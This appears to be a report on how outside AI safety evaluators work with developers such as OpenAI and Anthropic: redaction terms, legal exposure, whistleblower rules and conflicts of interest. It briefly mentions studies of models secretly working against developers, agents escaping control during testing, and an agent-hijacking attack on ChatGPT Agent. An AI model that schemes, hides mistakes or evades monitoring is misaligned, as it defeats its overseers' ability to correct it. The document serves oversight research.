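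Deeper access can come with stricter limits on publication. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators had been able to disclose such material in some earlier evaluations, and said they expected more transparency in future ones.

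### Anthropic's redactions

When METR reviews a developer's risk report, it may see more than the public does. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so that readers would know which ones they could not check.

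METR used another procedure for a report covering several developers. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

Most of the useful evidence was sensitive in METR's largest study at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and investigated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In its report, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

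METR's summary of the redactions appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

Anthropic used its right to redact to remove much of the evidence that METR had found most informative (most of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

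The redactions affected some of the findings readers would most want to check. METR had seen no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

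Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious, but it would apply to almost any detailed evidence about why Anthropic's research is speeding up, so a similar study under the same terms would probably also be hard for the public to check.

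The study's terms were still better for readers than those of the OpenAI monitoring pilot. Readers of the study know that evidence is missing, roughly what kind it is, and that METR chose its own conclusions, so they can decide how far to trust METR.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced separate terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions,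 which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted information.

The protected subjects are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design). CNA reports that METR has no access to these, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic can remove them from a publication. Both accounts could be true if METR learned such information by accident.

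Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, the only one in the third of Anthropic's three access tiers. SecureBio is in the first tier, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's position that developers can't remove unfavourable results, unless Anthropic uses its approval only to protect confidential information. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

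These terms followed a dispute about publication. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits.

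### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI promised access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

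Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR has also tentatively agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, a research organisation, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will look for such gaps during training. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

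Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each report will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo can therefore report gaps in its OpenAI work itself, whereas its decision to give no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 became public in Anthropic's system card.

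OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods.

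The ban on removing unfavourable findings is useful, but the most damaging evidence will often also be confidential. Suppose Apollo finds that a reward taught a model to hide its mistakes. OpenAI could object that the reward's design is a trade secret, and outsiders could not tell whether that was its real reason. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction may therefore protect readers better than the ban.

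Apollo's terms are stricter for conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which Apollo calls an attestation, or if Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a team stopped a capability test early because of a launch date. If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo can publish it, and the confirmation is strong evidence because it comes from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for logs showing when the test stopped. If it finds none, it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but it can't reveal what the employee said. A regulator would then know to ask questions, but the public would learn only that information was missing.

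### The dispute over employee-level access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story from NPR, reports that many safety researchers think the agreements fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

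Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An OpenAI employee with doubts about a test might well stay silent under that rule.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to start the programme, but he wrote that the programme did not meet Altman's earlier commitment. OpenAI had presented the programme as part of its obligations under the White House accord without mentioning that commitment, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company might be retreating from it.

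OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

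Whether OpenAI's narrower access is enough depends on what the evaluator is investigating. Apollo probably needs training records more than Slack messages to find out whether training rewarded deception. But an evaluator would want to read internal messages from the time to find out whether staff knew that a capability test was too weak.

The agreements differ most in how much control the developer has over the published text and whether the evaluator can disclose redactions:

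| Agreement | Developer's control | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-4 and early Claude | METR had no right to publish findings | – |
| METR on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR did so for GPT-5 |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Broad summary only, with redactions | Not independently |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | Redaction of any non-public information, but free publication of overall conclusions | Yes |
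| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Narrow redactions, no veto | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| SecureBio in Anthropic's first tier | Anthropic must approve publication | – |
| Apollo as embedded evaluator at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo can explain their effect |

### Missing caveats and approved caveats

If a developer can remove a caveat without a trace, its absence is weak evidence that the evaluator had enough time and access. In the earlier invented example, 180 of 1,000 releases had no routine caveat, and the developer had under-elicited the model in 20 of those, or about 11%. If developers secretly deleted half of all routine caveats, 590 reports would lack one, including 110 about under-elicited models. The chance of under-elicitation when a report had no caveat would then be about 19%, almost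 the same as the 20% before anyone read a report.

A missing caveat could even be a sign that the model was under-elicited. If careless developers deleted 80% of these caveats and careful ones deleted 25%, 484 reports would have no caveat, and 164 of those (about 34%) would be about under-elicited models. Nobody knows whether developers delete caveats, or how often.

A developer will find it harder to disown a caveat in a text it approved. If Norwell approved the words "four business days", a later claim by Norwell that Tarn had 20 would look odd. The approval may also help a court find that Norwell adopted the statement, which matters under the American hearsay rules.

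The developer can answer that it reviewed the text only for confidential information, as OpenAI did under its informal understanding with METR. This answer is more convincing against a forecast of higher scores than against a fact about access.

An evaluator may also soften a caveat to get approval. "We had four days, and scores were still rising" might become "our time was limited". A regulator would learn more from the successive drafts and the developer's comments than from the final wording.

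### Subpoenas, regulators and whistleblowers

A confidentiality clause can stop an evaluator from volunteering information, but it generally can't block a valid subpoena (a legal order to give evidence). The US Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege. California's Supreme Court wrote in *Williamson v. Superior Court* (1978) that courts have long treated agreements to suppress evidence as void.

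If California subpoenaed Tarn's report, Tarn would probably have to warn Norwell first, because many NDAs require notice so that the other side can object. Norwell could ask a court to narrow the subpoena or keep the material away from competitors and the public. California law gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege against disclosure, unless the privilege would tend to conceal fraud or cause some other injustice. The state's lawyers would likely see the full text under an order limiting who else could read it.

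If an official informally asked Tarn for the missing pages, such as by telephone, Tarn could breach its contract by sending them. It could instead ask for a subpoena, which would legally require it to answer.

Tarn might also argue that a court should not make it give expert opinions in someone else's dispute. Federal courts can excuse an expert whom neither side has hired from sharing the results of a study, but only if no party requested the study. This protection may not help Tarn if Norwell asked for the evaluation.

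The developer may be a better source than the evaluator. OpenAI has the full 61-page report on its monitoring system. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, so the two nonprofits may have few records of their own, though their staff could still testify from memory.

Legal privilege is a stronger barrier than an NDA. If Norwell's lawyers hired Tarn to help them give confidential legal advice, a court might protect their communications with Tarn even from a subpoena. Norwell would find it much harder to claim privilege for a test it had arranged in order to publish the results in its system card.

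Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, Norwell could not refuse a valid information request from the Commission just because Tarn's report was confidential. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it receives. But Article 91 does not apply to Tarn, so a Tarn employee who wanted to send the Commission unredacted logs would need whistleblower protection.

Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements. The directive can protect people who work for a company's contractors, and no contract can waive its protection. A person who reports through the proper channels isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. Tarn's employee would therefore need more than a belief that four days was too short. Evidence that Norwell had told the Commission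 Tarn had 20 days would be a much better basis. Protection for going to the press is narrower and usually requires that the authorities failed to act or that the danger is imminent.

American protection is less complete. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The rule covers only the developer's own employees, so it would not cover Tarn's staff.

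The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals from trade-secret claims when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It is less clear whether the Act also defeats a claim for breach of an NDA. If the suspected violation concerns securities law, such as a developer misleading investors about its safety testing, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting it to the agency.

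None of these rules gives an employee a general right to send confidential information to a private evaluator.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they dispute its account.

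Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages with that person to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

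In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it did not think a public exchange would resolve the matter.

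Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. According to the letter, as reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

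OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers shared. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* noted that the first reports did not identify the outside group either. Disappearing messages are consistent with an attempt to hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or used a minor one as a pretext.

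SB 53 might matter if the case reached a court. It does not list private evaluators among those an employee can report to, so it would probably not protect sharing secrets with METR. It could protect Korbak's warnings to managers if the warnings concerned a kind of danger the law covers. If he showed that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

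The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to explain clearly how employees may work with them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that a research leader at OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. He argues that the dismissals would nevertheless discourage others from speaking. An employee who is unsure of the rules might not tell an evaluator that an internal test ended early. The evaluator, not knowing that anything was missing, might then publish no caveat about that test.

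## How do money and dependence on access affect an evaluator's credibility?

An evaluator that is contractually free to publish a caveat may still soften it, because the developer decides who tests the next model. The evaluator may also have its own reasons to include a caveat. Its ties to the developer therefore matter, but they show only that it had a motive. Showing that the motive changed a report would require further evidence, such as a draft with a stronger warning than the published version.

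### Payment by developers

Some developers pay their evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

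SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does others without payment. It discloses whether each assessment was paid for and refuses funding that depends on the results.

A fee gives the developer more influence if the evaluator can't afford to lose it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors can come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company. Accenture doesn't face this risk. Anthropic's share of the investment is about $200 million a year, and even if all of it went to Accenture, it would be around 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

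A large evaluator can still be compromised by dependence on one client. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners and local office that handled the account depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did.

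### Free access and donations

METR takes no payment from developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily and, "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". He regards short testing windows and limited access as consequences of this problem.

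More money would not end an evaluator's dependence on developers for access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR could probably now pay for much of its own computing, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer doesn't want to share.

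Donors can create ties too. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists several charitable foundations among METR's funders, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put substantial resources into research on AI risks. In September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, indirectly help fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the funders Bass named, said the shares had not gone to that organisation.

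Even if the allegation were true, METR would have a weaker motive to please Anthropic than a paid contractor has, because the donor, not Anthropic, would control the money. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could also gain from harsh reports on OpenAI, so the direction of any bias would depend on which company METR was testing.

### Other business, investments and jobs

Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation work did not address this possible conflict of interest. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. Accenture would have trouble meeting one of their minimum conditions, reported by AFP, that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies.

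Goodfire, one of the four organisations embedded at OpenAI, has ties to two competing developers. It will use its software platform to study OpenAI's models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. A company that hopes to be bought has a reason to please the buyer, though Goodfire's reported refusal weakens that argument.

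Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, though he does not claim that Anthropic controls it. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of Goodfire's shareholders could benefit from a damaging report on OpenAI. But Goodfire also works for OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be lenient. These ties alone don't show whether a Goodfire report would be biased, or in which direction.

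People also move between evaluators and developers. Bak-Coleman writes that one of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic's acceleration was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's checklist for that study accurately recorded that no evaluator also worked for Anthropic at the time, but its question did not cover job offers. Bak-Coleman contrasts this question with the rules of the journal PNAS, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

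A former employee may also be hostile to the company. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told TIME in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and that she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. OpenAI could use this history to argue that METR is too harsh, even though others cite METR's free tokens as a reason to think it is too soft.

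Excluding everyone with such ties would be hard. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Apollo Research has a narrower rule that bars staff from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

### Public institutes

Government institutes don't need developers' fees. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and free of conflicts of interest. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so the institutes depend on developers for early access, as METR does. A government that wants to attract AI investment may also want to avoid a public quarrel with a developer.

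Dependence on access has not stopped the institutes from finding faults. In 2025, CAISI discovered two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them, but after more work it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI published this account as an example of successful collaboration. The case shows that a dependent evaluator can report bad news, at least when the developer can present the problem as solved.

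### The direction of the bias

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access has a reason to soften its criticism. If it publishes an unwelcome caveat anyway, it accepts some risk to its future access, so readers may reasonably give the caveat more weight.

Evaluators also gain from caveats. If someone later uses a model in an attack, an evaluator that warned it had little time to test the model will look better than one that gave no warning. Caveats can also help an evaluator argue for more work. Apollo Research argues that testing only a final checkpoint will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming, and that outsiders should examine how developers train their models. It intends to do such assessments itself. Apollo knows the subject better than most and may well be right, but it has an interest in persuading people of this.

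A developer may welcome some caveats. A warning to regulators that a model can probably do more than the test showed might also please investors. According to Scripps News, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates" how fast the company's development was accelerating. This directly criticized a safety document, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress is also good news for shareholders. The finding is some evidence of METR's independence, but weaker evidence than if it had been entirely bad for Anthropic.

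The effect of these motives depends on which caveats they add or remove. In the earlier invented example, developers had under-elicited the model in 200 of 1,000 releases. Evaluators wrote a specific caveat (one about a problem that probably also affected the developer's tests) in 100 of those 200 releases and in 80 of the other 800. In the table, only the evaluators' behaviour differs from that example.

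| Evaluators' behaviour | Under-elicited releases with the caveat | Adequate releases with the caveat | Chance of under-elicitation, given the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure either way | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| They drop half of all caveats at random | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| They drop 20% in under-elicited cases and 80% in adequate ones | 80 | 16 | 83% |
| They add caveats to protect themselves | 120 | 320 | 27% |

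Evaluators' fear of the developer makes a published caveat stronger evidence only if it leads them to drop minor caveats and keep serious ones. If they drop caveats at random, the ones that remain are no stronger as evidence than before. It is plausible that they keep the serious ones, because an evaluator is more likely to risk a quarrel over a serious problem, but nobody has measured this.

Comparing an evaluator's reports could help show whether it adjusts its caveats to please the developers it works with. METR has published three evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) without the developers' involvement. If warnings about weak elicitation were as common in those reports as in METR's reports on its partners' models, that would be evidence against this. The comparison would be imperfect because METR tested the Chinese models after release,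 without a deadline set by the developer.

### Cross-examination

American courts allow both sides to explore these motives. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), a bank robbery case, the Supreme Court held that the jury could hear that a defence witness and the defendant belonged to the same secret prison gang, whose members had allegedly sworn to lie for one another. The Federal Rules of Evidence did not expressly mention bias as a ground for attacking a witness, but the court held that it remained one, and that proof of bias is "almost always relevant" to credibility. Such bias can come from liking, disliking or fearing a party, or from self-interest. California's Evidence Code also lets courts consider a witness's bias, interest or other motive.

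Suppose California sues the invented developer Norwell, and an engineer from Tarn testifies that four days was too short to test N4. Norwell's lawyer would try to show that Tarn benefits from complaining. She might ask whether Tarn has lobbied for longer testing windows and whether it would be paid for the extra days. She could also ask how many of Tarn's last ten reports contained the same warning. If all ten did, she could argue that Tarn includes it to protect itself, regardless of what happened with N4.

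California's lawyer would then ask who decides whether Tarn will test Norwell's next model, and how much Norwell's free computing credits were worth. Suppose Tarn called N4's score of 52% "probably far too low" in an early draft, but wrote in the published version only that it expected higher scores with more elicitation. The lawyer would argue that Tarn had softened its opinion to avoid offending Norwell, so the court should take the remaining warning seriously. Norwell could answer that Tarn had corrected an exaggeration.

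Neither argument matters much for the number of days, because the court can check that against access logs. Bias matters most for the forecast of higher scores, which is harder to check.

The arguments reverse if Norwell relies on Tarn's favourable findings. California could then argue that the free credits and the hope of future access made Tarn too generous. California could consistently distrust Tarn's praise and trust its criticism, because those incentives would distort only the praise. Norwell's position would be more awkward, since it would be asking the court to believe Tarn's results while dismissing Tarn's account of their limits as self-serving.

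If a court admits Tarn's written statement under a hearsay exception and nobody from Tarn testifies, Federal Rule of Evidence 806 lets Norwell attack Tarn's credibility with the same evidence of bias. California probably couldn't use the exception for statements against interest, which requires that the witness be unavailable and that the statement was strongly against their financial or legal interests. A caveat that might annoy a developer is unlikely to meet the second requirement.

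### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such ties can change reports comes from other fields. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where the law required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

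The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new audit system, and the other 240 continued as before. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also held among auditors who worked under both systems, which suggests that the system mattered more than the auditors' own honesty. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

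The Gujarat case resembles AI evaluation in that developers also choose most of their evaluators. But the Gujarat auditors submitted false readings for money, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. The experiment also changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled payment would achieve alone. And it depended on a second measurement of the same chimney. AI evaluators have no measuring method as well established, although a second team could repeat a test on the same checkpoint.

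The bias in Gujarat was towards falsely reporting compliance, so the experiment is a reason to be careful about trusting a dependent evaluator's reassurance. It provides no direct evidence on whether such an evaluator's criticism deserves extra trust.

### Sponsored medical research

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

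The sponsored studies were not generally worse on the usual measures of quality, and were more often satisfactory on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. So an evaluator's good technique alone would not rule out an effect of sponsorship. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often than in other studies. This is a reason to compare an AI evaluation's raw scores with its summary, especially when the developer writes the summary in its system card.

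Sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference in the medical evidence, because companies may sponsor trials of the products they expect to succeed. The review is also about manufacturer-sponsored studies, so it is more relevant to Accenture's work for Anthropic than to METR, which takes no payment.

### Would enforcement discourage candour?

If regulators start using caveats against developers, developers may stop letting evaluators write them. Norwell could give Tarn less access or choose a friendlier evaluator. It could also ask for vaguer wording, and Tarn might agree in order to protect its access to the next model.

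How a developer is likely to respond to caveats depends on the law. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must normally use outside evaluators, so it can't easily avoid caveats by refusing all access and has more to gain from seeking softer wording. In California, no law gives evaluators a right of access, so a developer could refuse access or seek softer wording.

California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of this worry, because the state built much of its case on the company's own disclosures. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This was more than the company had disclosed publicly. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer.

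But OpenAI announced its agreements with four embedded evaluators on the same day that California sued. The lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI had said in early October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. However, OpenAI went ahead after California had served its subpoena, so legal pressure does not always make a developer refuse access to outside evaluators. OpenAI was also under political pressure to grant access, and one company's decision can't show what others will do.

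Regulators can reduce the risk by how they use caveats. If officials respond to a caveat only by requesting the developer's internal test records, rather than treating it as an admission, a careful developer has little to fear, because the records will show whether the capability was under-elicited. Regulators could also penalise false claims about evaluators' access more heavily than honest descriptions of short testing periods.

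Lawmakers could go further and restrict how courts use caveats. In civil lawsuits for damages, American aviation law bars courts from admitting the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of an accident, but lets them admit factual reports by the board's investigators. A similar rule for AI could let courts use the dates of access but exclude an evaluator's opinion about hidden capabilities. It would protect evaluators' candour, but it would also exclude that opinion in the rare case where the evaluator had found a serious fault in the developer's tests.

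### Mandatory access and random assignment

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate for outside evaluations would change this. Lawmakers have begun to move in that direction. CNBC reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, also provides for such organisations. Because a licence or a place on a register does not by itself give an evaluator access to a developer's systems before a release, the law would also have to specify how much access evaluators receive and when it begins.

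The main weakness of a mandate is that it can leave the choice of evaluator to the company being evaluated. In Gujarat, audits were already compulsory before the experiment, but the plants chose the auditors, and the auditors reported what the plants wanted. If Norwell must admit an evaluator but can pick which one, Tarn still has a reason to please Norwell.

Random assignment would remove that reason. If a regulator drew from four qualified evaluators, Tarn would have a one in four chance of testing Norwell's next model whether its last report was kind or harsh. This would work only if Norwell could not reject evaluators without a good reason. Another difficulty is that perhaps only two or three organisations have the skills for a particular test. The draw might also pick a team with no suitable scaffold, though the regulator could reduce this problem by drawing months before the release.

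### Pooled funding

In a pooled system, developers or taxpayers would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer would choose which evaluations to pay for. Anthropic supports such a system in the long term. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which helped draft part of the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

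A fund would most help evaluators that now take developers' fees, and could also pay for the computing power that METR gets free. It would not help an evaluator that fears losing access more than losing money. Whoever controls the fund would also have influence over the evaluators it pays. If the largest developers supplied most of the money and sat on its board, an evaluator might hesitate to criticise any of them.

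### Fixed reporting forms

Every evaluator could answer the same questions on a fixed form, such as when access began and ended, which tests it dropped, who imposed each limit and whether scores were still rising. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard of this kind for how developers report chemical and biological tests. This could reduce bias in both directions, because Norwell could hardly take offence at an answer that every evaluator has to give, and Tarn could not make a minor problem look serious by choosing to mention it.

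The form would also have to include the test's purpose, because a testing period too short for full elicitation may be long enough to compare two models. OpenAI suggests that reports specify whether an evaluation was meant to elicit a capability, test a safeguard or compare models.

Bak-Coleman's main criticism of AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is that its checklist covers current employment but not recent jobs or pending offers. He also argues that it can't address the pressure that comes from wanting future access. A better checklist could cover the job offers. It could also include a question about whether the evaluator hopes to test the developer's next model, but nearly every evaluator would answer yes, so the answers would do little to distinguish them.

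### Protection for evaluators

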